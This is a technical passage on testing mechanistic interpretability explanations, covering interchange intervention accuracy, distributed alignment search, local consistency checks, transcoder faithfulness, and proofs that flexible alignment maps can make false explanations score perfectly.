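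Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a rotation of this kind. It begins with a hypothesis about the algorithm and a place to look, such as the internal state after a particular layer. This state is a long list of numbers h. DAS chooses k perpendicular directions, collects them as the columns of a matrix R, and swaps only the part of the state that lies along them:

h_new = h_b + R Rᵀ (h_s − h_b)

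Here h_b is the state on the base input and h_s is the state on the source input. After each swap, DAS compares the network's output with the high-level model's, then adjusts the directions so that the network gives more probability to the high-level model's output. It repeats this over many pairs of inputs without changing the network's weights.

A task from Geiger and colleagues shows why such a search is useful. A network receives two pairs of shapes and must classify them as alike if both pairs contain two identical shapes or neither does. The obvious algorithm checks each pair and compares the results. They first built a network by hand to follow this algorithm, and their code confirmed that it passes every test: 81 plain inputs, 6,561 combinations of a base with one source, and 531,441 combinations with two. When they trained a network on the task instead, they couldn't tell from its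 weights whether it used the algorithm, but DAS found a rotation under which it did.

A high score after DAS supports a weaker claim than a high score for a component that someone named in advance. DAS searches for the k directions that best behave as the hypothesis requires, so a high score shows only that some set of k directions behaves that way. Limiting the search to rotations matters because a sufficiently flexible alignment map can make a wrong explanation fit.

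A low score is also ambiguous, because the network may not use the variable, or may store it in another layer or encode it nonlinearly.

### Why 100% is not enough

IIA compares only outputs, so like the other scores, it can't detect a wrong description of an unused component. E4 describes h4 as a OR b, but h4 is actually a XOR b. Swapping h4 never changes the output in either the network or E4, so the accuracy is 100%.

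E4 fails the full definition of causal abstraction, but counting matching outputs alone would not reveal this. On the inputs (0,0) and (1,1), h4 is 0, but E4 requires it to be 0 on the first and 1 on the second. No alignment map can translate the same activation into two different values. Geiger and colleagues note that this can happen when we let the inputs define the map implicitly, and that the abstraction then doesn't hold.

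A wrong explanation can also score 100% when every component affects the output, if we swap only one component at a time. Take a different network that computes a AND b. It has five components, all equal to a AND b, and it outputs 1 if at least three of them are 1. Now suppose someone proposes this explanation:

- Two of the components are copies of a.
- Another two are copies of b.
- The fifth is a AND b.
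- The output is 1 if at least four of the five are 1.

This explanation is wrong about four of the components and about the rule for combining them, but it passes every test that makes a single swap. In the network, one swap can never overturn the majority, so the output stays at a AND b. In the explanation, all five components are 1 on the input (1,1), and at least four are still 1 after a swap. On any other input, at most two are 1, and a swap can raise this to at most three. The explanation's output therefore also stays at a AND b.

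Swapping two components at once exposes the error. With (1,1) as the base and (0,1) as the source, swapping the two supposed copies of a leaves three of the network's components at 1, so the network outputs 1. The explanation also has three components at 1, but it needs four to output 1, so it outputs 0. Over all 16 pairs of inputs, the accuracy for this double swap is 3/4.

Variables sometimes act together, so changing one at a time may not be enough to distinguish two models. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* therefore allows interventions on any number of variables. Geiger and colleagues' definition of IIA also allows several swaps at once, each with its own source. Researchers still have to choose which combinations to try. With five components there are 31 possible sets to swap, and with 30 there are about a billion.

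IIA also leaves out values that never occur on real inputs, such as h1 = 0 together with h2 = 1 in the toy network.

This gap matters for steering, in which researchers push a network's internal state in a chosen direction to change its behaviour. Geiger and colleagues point out that steering may act on a part of the state that is the same for every input. Swapping that part between inputs would change nothing, so we could not use even a perfect IIA to predict what happens when someone pushes on it. Conversely, they note that successful steering shows how to control a network but not how it normally reasons.

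### Results from language models

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark also compares methods for locating high-level variables and scores them mostly by IIA. Each method must find the part of the internal state that matches a variable in a given algorithm. Besides DAS, Mueller and colleagues tested one method that selects individual neurons and another that selects features from a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to represent internal states as combinations of a few features from a large set. As a baseline, the researchers swapped the whole state at one position in the text.

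The table gives accuracies in percent. The first number in each cell is the average over layers, and the number in brackets is the accuracy at the best layer.

| Variable and model | DAS | Selected neurons | Autoencoder features | Whole state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right answer, Gemma-2 | 77 (93) | 63 (84) | 51 (65) | 44 (77) |
| Continent of a city, Gemma-2 | 75 (85) | 66 (71) | 64 (72) | 48 (62) |
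| Carried 1, Llama-3.1 | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |
| Carried 1, Gemma-2 | 31 (35) | 33 (43) | 32 (44) | 29 (35) |

DAS usually did best. This did not surprise Mueller and colleagues, because DAS is the only one of these methods that learns its features from the algorithm under test. Features from sparse autoencoders were generally no better than plain neurons.

The first row comes from multiple-choice questions. The hypothesis is that the model first works out the position of the right answer in the list, and then looks up the letter at that position. Suppose the right answer is fourth in the base question, with the letter D, and second in the source question, with the letter K. If we swap in the source question's position, the model should answer B, the second letter in the base question. If we swap in the source question's letter, it should answer K. If the swap has no effect,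 it will still answer D. An accuracy of 93% on this test is good evidence for a separate position variable, because the three possibilities lead to different answers.

The continent test also checks that a swap changes only the attribute it targets. A model's state for "Paris" contains information about the city's country, continent and language. If we swap only the country, the model's answer to a question about the continent should stay the same. Half of the tests require the answer to change, and the other half require it to stay the same. Swapping the whole state scores badly because it replaces all three attributes.

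The results for the carried 1 are much weaker. Mueller and colleagues chose the source at random for half of the tests, so replacing the carry should change the answer in only about half of those. In the other half of the tests, the answer should always change. A part of the state with no influence on the answer would therefore give the expected result in about a quarter of all tests. Mueller and colleagues describe Gemma-2's results as at chance and Llama-3.1's as showing only faint signs of success. They suggest that these models may have no variable for the carry, or may store it in a form that none of the methods can find.

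All these scores exclude examples where the model gets either the base or the source input wrong. Gemma-2 answered only 65% of the addition problems correctly, so an explanation of its arithmetic could score 100% without accounting for any of its mistakes. For the indirect-object task, the benchmark instead measures similarity by the squared error in the predicted logit difference. This tests whether the explanation predicts how strongly the model prefers one name, as well as which name it chooses.

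### Trading accuracy against strength

An intermediate score such as 70% is hard to interpret. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) ask in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* whether an explanation with this score is mostly right or completely misleading. They suspect that a network might follow one algorithm on some inputs and a different one on others.

In one experiment, GPT-2 small was trained to add three numbers from 1 to 10, X + Y + Z, and learned to do so perfectly. DAS was then used in each layer to look for each of the three numbers, each sum of two numbers, and the total. Up to layer 4, DAS could locate the three numbers separately. By layer 11, it could find only the total. In between, the sums of two numbers had intermediate scores, and X + Y scored higher than the other two. This is probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right,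 so at Y it has access to X but not yet to Z.

The hypothesis that some part of the state determines the total scored 100% in every layer, including those where no addition had taken place. Pîslar and colleagues call this the trivial model. It predicts only that replacing this part with its value from the source input will produce the source's answer, which will happen if the part carries everything relevant about the input. Like E1, it contains no claim about the steps between the input and the answer.

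They therefore report a second number, strength, the share of inputs that an explanation covers without falling back on the trivial model. Their method assigns each input to one of several candidate algorithms. For each algorithm, it searches for a large group of inputs within which swaps reach a chosen accuracy. It keeps the largest group, repeats the search on the remaining inputs, and assigns any inputs left over to the trivial model.

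Combining algorithms helped most when the required accuracy was high. In a second task, GPT-2 evaluated 64 logical expressions, such as NOT (X AND NOT Y). At a required accuracy of 100%, no single algorithm covered more than half of the inputs, while two of the combinations covered 75% and 88%. At 80%, every single algorithm and every combination covered all the inputs, so a score of 80% could not distinguish between the candidates on this task.

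The combined explanations have their own weakness. The method forms the groups after the swaps have been run, based on which ones succeeded. It lists the inputs in each group but gives no rule for why an input belongs to one group and not another.

We can apply the same procedure to E2 in the toy network. All of E2's errors when we swap h1 occur when the base input is (1,1). If we assign (1,1) to the trivial model, E2 is 100% accurate on the other three inputs and has a strength of 75%. But (1,1) is the only input for which the network outputs 1.

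## Which tests catch a wrong claim about local dependencies?

E4's false claim about h4 can pass a faithfulness test, causal scrubbing and interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), because all three detect errors only at the network's output. To catch it, we have to check h4 itself. A locally consistent abstraction is an explanation that agrees with the network at every component it describes, given the values of that component's direct inputs.

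### Checking one step at a time

The test goes through the explanation's variables one by one. Let X be one of these variables, Z the matching component of the network, and p the values of the components that feed Z. The network computes Z with a rule f_Z, and the explanation computes X with a rule f_X. With τ as the alignment map, the explanation is locally consistent at X if

f_X(τ(p)) = τ(f_Z(p))

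On the left, we translate the values that feed the component and then apply the explanation's rule. On the right, we compute the component with the network and then translate the result. This condition is close to the one Lorenz and Tull impose in component-level abstraction. The left side omits any components feeding Z that the explanation treats as irrelevant.

The map τ must leave the network's inputs and final output unchanged. Otherwise, τ could map every output to the same value, and an explanation could pass without explaining anything.

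Exact agreement at every step guarantees agreement at the output. Take a network with two steps, h = f1(x) and y = f2(h), and an explanation with the rules g1 and g2. If the explanation is locally consistent, then g1(x) = τ(f1(x)) and g2(τ(h)) = f2(h). Putting the first equation into the second gives

g2(g1(x)) = g2(τ(f1(x))) = f2(f1(x))

The explanation's output therefore equals the network's output, and the same substitution works for any number of steps. If the equations hold for every input, the outputs agree for every input. For the outputs to agree under interventions too, the equations must also hold for combinations of values that never occur on ordinary runs.

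### How small errors grow

Explanations of trained networks seldom match them exactly, so we need to know what happens when each step is slightly wrong. Suppose a network doubles a number ten times, but according to an explanation, each step doubles the number and adds 0.01. A local test gives each step of the explanation the network's own value from the step before, so it finds an error of 0.01 at every step, for a total of 0.10.

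If we instead run the explanation from start to finish, each step also doubles the error it inherits. The error is 0.01 after one step, 0.03 after two, 0.07 after three and 10.23 after ten. More generally, if each step adds an error of at most ε and multiplies the existing error by at most K, then after n steps the error is at most

ε × (1 + K + K² + … + Kⁿ⁻¹)

The bracket is 1,023 for ten doubling steps and just under 2 for ten halving steps. With halving, the error at the output would be less than 0.02, which is smaller than the sum of the local errors, 0.10. That sum is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from it how wrong the output will be unless we also know K.

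Local errors can also cancel. If the explanation adds 0.01 at one doubling step and subtracts 0.02 at the next, its output is exactly right, so a test of the output misses both errors, which a local test would find.

Whether an error of 10.23 matters depends on the question. If the input is 1, the network outputs 1,024 and the explanation outputs 1,034.23, which is only 1% too high. If the input is 0, the network outputs 0.

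A more extreme case is a program that simulates a double pendulum, with an explanation that does the same calculation but rounds each number to fewer digits. Starting from the same state, the two compute almost exactly the same next state. But the motion of a double pendulum is chaotic, so after enough steps they give unrelated positions. The explanation is therefore excellent for answering questions about how the program works, but it can't predict where the pendulum will be in the distant future.

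### Invented and missing mechanisms

A local test rejects E4's claim about h4, because even the best possible alignment map makes the claim true on only three of the four inputs.

A completely invented mechanism would pass a test that compares only outputs, as long as its outputs matched the network's. For example, if a network always outputs the same number, any proposed mechanism that always produces that number would pass.

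Local tests have a different weakness, which is that they can accept an explanation that leaves out a duplicate. E2 claims that y = h1 AND h3, while the network computes (h1 OR h2) AND h3. The verdict depends on where we get the values of h1, h2 and h3:

- If all three come from the same input, h1 and h2 are equal, so E2's rule always gives the right answer. The test accepts E2.
- If each comes from a separate random input, h1 can be 0 while h2 and h3 are 1. The network then outputs 1 and E2 predicts 0. This happens 1/8 of the time, so the test rejects E2.

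Mixing values from several inputs tests what y depends on, while taking all the values from one input tests only what y is on ordinary runs, which is a local query at the level of association. Anyone who reports that an explanation is locally consistent should therefore say which kind of test it passed.

The table compares the four tests. "Accepted" means that the explanation gets a perfect score.

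| | Circuit faithfulness | Causal scrubbing | IIA | Local consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| E2 | Accepted if we ablate with zeros or averages; rejected with values from other inputs | Rejected | Rejected if we swap h1 alone; accepted if we swap h1 and h2 together | Accepted with values from one input; rejected with values from several |
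| E3 | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| E4 | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Rejected |

E1 makes no claim about the network's internals, so these tests have nothing to check. If we treated the whole network as a single step, each test would only compare outputs on ordinary inputs, and E1 would pass.

Local tests also catch some errors that other tests catch only with the right combination of interventions. In the network with five identical components, the false explanation passed every test that swapped one component, and only swapping two at once exposed it. A local test rejects it at the first component, which is 0 on both (0,1) and (1,0). According to the explanation, that component copies a, which differs between these inputs. Local tests need only one check per component, however many combinations of swaps are possible.

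Even the stricter local test can miss an error that IIA catches. Suppose we add a component h5 = h1 XOR h2 to the toy network and change the final output to y XOR h5. On real inputs h5 is always 0, so the final output is still y. Someone proposes E3 as the explanation and says h5 has no effect. A local test of the last step takes the values of y and h5 from real inputs, so h5 is 0 however we mix them, and the explanation passes. But if we run the network on (1,1) and swap in h1 from (0,1), h5 becomes 1 and the final output becomes 0, while the explanation predicts 1. Local tests miss this error because they never pass an unusual value on to the next step.

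The alignment map can also make a test give the wrong result. Researchers rarely know in advance which activation stands for which value, so they may have to learn the map from data. Suppose E4 claimed that h4 is always 1. A learned map could translate both 0 and 1 into 1, and this false claim would pass. The claim would fail if we had fixed the map in advance so that 0 stands for 0 and 1 for 1. A poorly trained map can also make a correct explanation fail.

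### The same outputs from different steps

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva built networks that do the same task in different ways. They wrote six algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and two look for duplicates by counting. Sun and Toneva made 100 transformers for each algorithm, and all 600 were at least 96% accurate.

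They then compared the networks' internal states by measuring how well a linear map translates between them. The score is near 1 when versions of the two networks are hard to tell apart by this measure. It was high for networks with the same algorithm, and averaged 0.43 within the group of sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. Comparing internal states separated the algorithms, which accuracy alone would not have done. However, the comparison shows only that the steps differ, and we would still need an explanation to know what they are.

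Researchers can also mistake an internal pattern for a step in the computation. Some language models do part of their reasoning in "latent thoughts", internal states that the model feeds back into itself instead of writing out words. Earlier studies found patterns in these states that looked like intermediate steps, such as a search through several possible paths. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) reports similar patterns in comparison models that lacked the feedback.

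They also removed the latent thoughts from Coconut, one of the models with feedback. Its accuracy fell from 35.7% to 7.7% on arithmetic problems, but only from 98.0% to 97.8% on a task that required following links in a graph. The search pattern came from the graph task, where the model hardly needed the thoughts. In this respect the pattern resembles h4, whose value we can read but the network doesn't use. However, Aswal and colleagues note that a thought the model can do without may still affect it when present.

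### When a neuron activates and what it does

A verbal description of a neuron can be a claim about when the neuron activates or about what it does to the output, and these two kinds of claim need different tests. In 2023, Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 write short descriptions, such as "days of the week", for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. They scored each description by how well GPT-4 could use it to predict the neuron's activations.

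Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, examined 300 of the best-scoring descriptions. For each, they generated sentences containing words or phrases that fit the description, and searched a large collection of text for places where the neuron activated. On average, the neuron activated for 64% of the phrases that fit its description, and the description fit 50% of the phrases that activated the neuron. For example, the neuron described as "days of the week" did not activate for "Thursday" in one sentence.

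The original scores had missed these errors because they were based on only ten texts per neuron, the five that activated it most strongly and five random ones. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that activates only for "2000" but has the description "year 2000 and 2001". If one text in a thousand contains "2001", there is only a 0.5% chance that any of the five random texts does. The description would therefore usually get a perfect score despite being wrong about "2001".

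Huang and colleagues tested the neurons' effects with interchange interventions. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model should answer 2024. If a set of neurons carries the year, replacing their values with those from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. The researchers used tasks like this to test groups of neurons whose descriptions mentioned numbers, verbs, times or places. On most tasks, the neurons selected using GPT-4's descriptions had about as much effect as randomly chosen ones. Neurons with descriptions about numbers had more effect than random ones, but much less than neurons chosen by how closely their activations tracked the relevant words.

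The two tests can give different results. "a XOR b" perfectly describes when h4 activates, but swapping h4 has no effect on the output. A neuron with a duplicate, such as h2, may appear to have no effect when we swap it alone. Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the model's behaviour as predicted. This is good evidence against using the descriptions to choose which single neuron to edit, but weaker evidence that the descriptions are wrong about when the neurons activate.

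More recent methods measure both what activates a feature and how the feature affects the model's output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) tests whether a feature activates more on text that fits its description than on neutral text. It also tests whether the description matches the text the model generates when researchers strengthen the feature. The two scores can favour different descriptions. *FADE* (2025) reports that descriptions based on the words a feature promotes were worse at predicting when the feature activates, but better at predicting its effect on the output.

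The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) calls tests of a feature's effect on the output the most rigorous. They are the right tests for a claim about what a feature does, but for a claim about what activates it, they have the same weakness as the other output tests, as E4 shows.

### Layers that match on values but respond differently

Some explanations take the form of a second network. For example, researchers train a transcoder to predict the output of one MLP layer of a language model from that layer's input, using only a few active features at a time out of a large set. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) reports that, for language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoder features were at least as easy to interpret as those from sparse autoencoders. Researchers can replace a model's MLPs with transcoders and trace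 circuits through the features of this replacement model.

Training a transcoder is much like running a local test with values from one input, because the transcoder receives the layer's real input and is trained to match the layer's output. In the informal note *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) points out that this limits how far a transcoder can depart from the model. Similarly, two sorting programs that have the same memory contents after every step are probably the same program. But Olah also shows that a transcoder can match a layer's outputs and still compute them differently, which he calls mechanistic unfaithfulness.

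In Olah's example, the layer takes a list of numbers and computes the absolute value of each one separately. A transcoder normally learns to do the same. Olah then made 5% of the training examples identical, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder learned a feature that activates on this list and produces the whole output. Training rewards transcoders for using few features, and on this list one feature can replace three.

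Suppose, to keep the numbers simple, that the new feature's activation is x1 + x2 + x3 − 2 when this is positive and 0 otherwise, and that the transcoder copies this number into the first three places of its output. On the repeated list, the feature's activation is 1, and the output is correct. Now change the first number from 1 to 0.8:

| | First three inputs | Layer's output | Transcoder's output |
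|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated list | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| First number changed | 0.8, 1, 1 | 0.8, 1, 1 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 |

The transcoder matches the layer's output on the repeated list but misrepresents what that output depends on. Each of the transcoder's outputs depends on all three inputs, while each of the layer's outputs depends only on the input in the same position.

We can measure this with the Jacobian, a table of numbers that shows how fast each output changes when we slightly change each input. For the three places in this example, the layer's Jacobian has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, while the transcoder's consists entirely of ones. To compare them, we multiply matching entries, add up the products and divide by the sizes of the two tables:

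alignment = Σ J_layer × J_transcoder / (‖J_layer‖ × ‖J_transcoder‖)

An alignment of 1 means the two respond in the same pattern to small changes in the input. Here it is 3 / (√3 × 3), or about 0.58, even though their outputs on the repeated list are identical. When Olah trained the transcoder with an added penalty for differences between the Jacobians, it no longer learned the special feature, though some of its other features were still slightly off.

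### Evidence from transcoders for language models

Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, compared the Jacobians of transcoders with those of the real layers in an 18-layer language model. Transcoders seemed to become less faithful by this measure as they got larger. When a transcoder has 50 active features, small changes to the input can move its output in at most 50 independent directions, while the real layer's output may move in many more. Lindsey and colleagues had better results with an alternative in which each active unit applies a whole linear transformation to the input, so a few units can respond in many directions.

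They also argue that transcoders can break a general method into many special cases. Transcoders for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic, had features for single addition facts, such as that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Other research suggests that language models represent numbers geometrically, so a few simple operations can handle all such sums. Features for separate facts can give the right answers without showing this structure.

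*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) found a Jacobian alignment of only about 0.3 for a transcoder of one layer of Gemma 3 4B. Almost all of it came from features that closely matched single neurons in the original layer, which alone had an alignment of about 0.3, compared with about 0.05 for all the others. These neuron-like features were also more likely to reappear when the researchers retrained the transcoder from a different random starting point.

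An alignment of 0.3 is better than it looks. Olah expects even a good transcoder to score below 1, because a model may spread one feature over several neurons that also help represent other features. The layer's Jacobian then includes small responses unrelated to the active feature, which a clear explanation should leave out. Shabalin and Piotrowski also tested only responses to very small changes. They did find features for specific two-word phrases that no single neuron represented, though they are unsure how much the original model uses such features.

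Their study also shows that matching a layer's output more closely doesn't always preserve the model's behaviour better. They kept only the most active neurons in each layer and trained a simple linear correction for the result. This method reconstructed the layers' outputs less accurately than transcoders did, but kept the model's next-word predictions closer to the original. So some of what the transcoders reproduced made little difference to those predictions.

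### Skipping a step

In an ordinary transcoder, each feature contributes to the output of one layer. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can also contribute directly to all later layers. This helps when several layers build up the same feature, but it also means the transcoder can skip steps in the model's computation.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem in a small Boolean network with a known mechanism. The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). Its first layer computes the two XORs, and its second layer combines them. The cross-layer transcoder reproduced the outputs of both layers using only features that read the original inputs, with no active features in the second layer. The transcoder therefore represents the final answer as depending directly on a, b, c and d, while in the network it depends on the results of the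 two XORs. Forcing both XOR results to 0 would make the network's answer always "false", but wouldn't change the transcoder's prediction for the second layer.

A common penalty on active features encourages this shortcut, because it increases relatively little when an already active feature contributes to more layers. The penalty depends on the square root of the sum of the squared contributions, so it is about twice as large for a feature that contributes equally to four layers as for one that contributes to a single layer. Using a separate feature for each of the four layers would make the total penalty about four times as large.

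There is some evidence of the same problem in language models. In an analysis with ordinary transcoders, the model appeared to process one passage from a software licence by combining general grammatical knowledge with some memorised text, whereas with the cross-layer transcoder it appeared to have simply memorised the passage. At least one of these explanations is wrong or incomplete, but nobody knows the true mechanism, so it is unclear which. In two other cross-layer transcoders, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the more a feature contributed to later layers, the less it resembled any single neuron, though they call this result preliminary.

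### Proving a bound for each layer

All the tests so far use a sample of inputs or small changes around them. Ladner and Althoff instead look for a guarantee. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, take a sentence and define a region of internal states that includes the states produced by similar sentences. They then ask for the smallest number δ such that, for every state h in this region,

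|MLP(h) − transcoder(h)| ≤ δ

in every coordinate of the output. Searching for bad cases gives a lower limit for δ, and a mathematical proof gives an upper limit. For sparse autoencoders, they bound the difference between the internal state and its reconstruction.

In GPT-2, the differences were substantial at every layer, generally larger for transcoders than for sparse autoencoders, and tended to increase in later layers. The lower limit rose as well as the upper one, so the increase was not just due to weak proofs. Retraining the layer 6 sparse autoencoder with the guarantee in mind reduced the upper limit by about 90%.

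A replacement model can have a small error bound at every layer and still behave differently from the original model. In one set of experiments with a cross-layer replacement model, researchers changed some features and predicted the effects on others. The predictions were reasonably good for features a few layers later but much worse for features many layers later.

To extend their guarantees to the whole model, Ladner and Althoff would need to show that every state leaving one block of layers falls within the region where they have proved a bound for the next block. They haven't shown this yet. At layer 6 of GPT-2, for example, the region is about five times too small.

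## Can a false explanation get a perfect interventional score?

Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for the alignment map between a network's states and an explanation's values that makes the explanation fit best. If the search covers enough possible maps, even a false explanation can reach an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%.

### A recoding that makes a false explanation fit

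The toy network shows how this can happen. Its component h4 computes a XOR b, and nothing reads h4. Consider a new explanation, E5, in which the output does depend on h4:

y = a AND NOT h4, where h4 = a XOR b

E5 gives the right output on all four inputs, because NOT (a XOR b) equals b whenever a is 1. If we match E5's variable with h4 and swap h4 alone, the network's output never changes, and E5 predicts that output correctly for 12 of the 16 pairs of base and source inputs.

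Now suppose the alignment map can recode the whole hidden state. Ordinary runs produce four hidden states, one for each input. The map labels each state with two bits, a and d, where d = a XOR b. To swap d, we replace the d in the base input's label with the source's d, then set the hidden state to the one with the new label.

For example, the base (1,1) has the label a = 1, d = 0, and the source (0,1) has d = 1. Taking d from the source gives the new label a = 1, d = 1, which belongs to the input (1,0). In that state the network outputs 0, as E5 predicts. The network and E5 agree on all 16 pairs, so E5 scores 100%.

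The network still doesn't use h4. To find the state for a new label, the map has to compute b from a and d, and the network then computes a AND b. The step from d to the output therefore happens partly in the map. If an engineer trusts the score and sets h4 itself to 1 on the input (1,1), E5 predicts an output of 0, but the network outputs 1. E5 is right about ordinary outputs but wrong about interventional and counterfactual queries that involve h4, and about the local query of what y depends on.

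### Any algorithm, any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a much more general result. Suppose the alignment map can be any invertible function of each layer's state. Then every algorithm for a task matches every network that performs the task, with an IIA of 100%, under five conditions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, which means that we could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts and digital images.
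2. Different inputs produce different states at every layer. Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem about prompts makes this plausible for transformers.
3. At every layer, each possible output has at least one state that would produce it.
4. The network is deep and wide enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with a spare coordinate in each layer.
5. The network performs the task correctly.

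The proof constructs the map layer by layer. At each layer, it labels every state the network can reach before a swap at that layer with a list of real numbers, chosen so that any one of them identifies the state. This is possible because there are only countably many such states, while the real numbers are uncountable. One number in the list stands for the algorithm's variable. Since this number identifies the whole state, we can work out the variable's value from it.

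After a swap, the list combines numbers from two different states. No state already has this list as its label, so the list can be assigned to any unused state. It still identifies both the base and the source, which together determine the algorithm's output. The proof assigns the list to an unused state that makes the network produce this output. Condition 3 guarantees that such states exist, and there are uncountably many of them, so no state has to be used twice.

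The resulting map is like an enormous lookup table, and after a swap the network only needs to produce the output that the map selects. Sutter and colleagues call this an extreme form of overfitting. Their theorem shows that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples or that a learned map would work on new inputs.

### Perfect scores from untrained models

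They therefore tested whether such maps can be learned in practice. They compared three kinds: selecting individual neurons, a linear map like the one DAS uses, and an invertible neural network, which can represent complicated nonlinear maps.

One task was hierarchical equality, which involves comparing two pairs of items and which Geiger and colleagues used to illustrate DAS. The trained networks were over 99% accurate. With linear maps, the variables for the two comparisons were much harder to find in the third layer than in earlier ones. With nonlinear maps, the scores were nearly perfect in every layer, so the apparent difference between layers depended on the kind of map. In untrained networks with random weights, the most complex map still reached an IIA of over 80%.

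One algorithm, which copies the first item and then computes the answer in a single step, scored only about 50% with every kind of map. The theorem implies that a suitable map exists, at least for a countable set of inputs, but the nonlinear maps in the experiment were probably not powerful enough to represent it.

The other task was indirect-object identification in Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The proposed algorithm uses one internal variable, whether the names occur in the order ABAB or ABBA, to choose the right name. With a nonlinear map, this algorithm scored 100% in randomly initialised models of every size. Only the models with at least 160 million parameters learned the task. For the two smaller sizes, the algorithm fitted the trained models worse than the untrained ones.

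The theorem does not cover these untrained models, because they can't do the task. Its proof suggests why the scores are high anyway. A swap between two different inputs always produces a new label, so the map can determine the output in every such test.

For the largest model, the map needed for a high score became simpler during training. The model itself began to learn the task at around step 3,000.

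| Alignment map | When its IIA was nearly perfect |
|---|---|
| Nonlinear, 8 layers | Throughout, including before training |
| Nonlinear, 4 layers | Most of the time, with a dip at step 1,000 |
| Nonlinear, 1 or 2 layers | Later in training |
| Linear | Only once the model was fully trained |

A perfect score with the 8-layer map does not show whether the model can do the task. The linear map's score followed the model's ability much more closely, but it was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so even a linear map may learn part of the task.

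### Which maps should count?

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) treat the choice of map as part of the claim. They say that a system implements an algorithm relative to a class of admissible translations. This means that we can translate the system's variables into new ones, using a translation from the class, and then group the new variables to obtain the algorithm. The toy network thus implements E5 relative to the class of all invertible translations, but not relative to the class of translations that keep each neuron separate.

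Geiger, Harding and Icard discuss a similar case. One circuit checks whether the first two of four inputs match, checks whether the last two match, and compares the results. Another checks the first two but computes the final answer directly from all four. We can translate the second circuit into the first, because comparing its first check with its answer reveals whether the last two inputs match. But to set the result of the first check in the translated circuit, we have to replace two mechanisms in the second circuit. They ask whether we would want to say that the second circuit implements the first.

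Philosophers have debated this problem for decades. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if we can map physical states to computational states however we like, claims that a system performs a computation become trivial. Many philosophers responded by requiring the mapping to preserve causal and counterfactual relations too. The theorem shows that this requirement doesn't prevent triviality if the mapping is otherwise unrestricted.

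If claims are made relative to a class of translations, two researchers who use different classes can disagree about E5 without either being wrong. This doesn't tell them which class to use. Geiger, Harding and Icard say the choice should depend on what we want from explanations, and connect it to prediction and generalisation. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case.

One proposal is to prefer simple maps, but this requires deciding how much accuracy is worth giving up for simplicity. Researchers faced the same difficulty with probes, classifiers trained to read a piece of information from a network's activations. A powerful probe may learn to compute the information even if the network doesn't, and researchers never agreed on how to weigh a probe's complexity against its accuracy.

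Another proposal is to test the map on cases not used to train it. This revealed the problem in one experiment on indirect objects, where the map's accuracy was low on test sentences that shared no names with the training sentences. The same kind of map had done well on new sentences with familiar names, so the result depends on what is new about the test cases. Held-out cases are a good way to detect memorisation, but they would not expose E5, whose recoding is correct for every possible pair of inputs.

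The most common restriction is to allow only linear maps, as DAS does. Researchers have found many variables this way, and Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no causal variable in a pretrained large language model that required a nonlinear map. However, small recurrent networks do contain variables that require one.

### Linear maps can also find spurious features

In the toy network, no linear map gives E5 a perfect score. The network outputs 1 if the total h1 + h2 + 2 × h3 is at least 3. With (1,1) as the base and (0,1) as the source, a perfect score requires the swap to lower the total from 4 to below 3. Exchanging the base and source reverses the change made by a linear swap, so the total for (0,1) rises from 2 to above 3. The network then outputs 1, while E5 predicts 0. This can be the only error, so the best linear map gets 15 of the 16 pairs right (94%).

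*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps can lead to the same kind of mistake in language models. In its opening thought experiment, a model that correctly uses singular verbs with singular subjects is given an extra neuron. This neuron records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything the model does.

For example, suppose the gender neuron is −1 for "the man" and 1 for "the woman", and the model's value for grammatical number is −0.5 for both. A negative number value leads to a singular verb and a positive one to a plural verb. The two states are then (−1, −0.5) and (1, −0.5), which differ by (2, 0). If we replace only the part of the "the man" state along the diagonal direction (1, 1) with the same part of the "the woman" state, we add (1, 1) and get (0, 0.5), so the model now predicts a plural verb. The model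 has no variable through which gender controls the verb, but this result makes it look as if we have found one.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues call this a parasite feature. It combines a discriminative direction, which separates two groups of inputs, with a steering direction, which changes the output. The two directions have no causal connection in the model, but the map turns a difference along the discriminative direction into a change along the steering direction.

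They prove that an invertible linear map can do this if the two groups are far enough apart. Suppose the map multiplies a difference along the discriminative direction by k and adds the result along the steering direction. A swap between groups must move the state far enough to change the output, while a swap within a group must not change it:

k × 2δ_disc ≥ max + δ_steer and k × spread < gap

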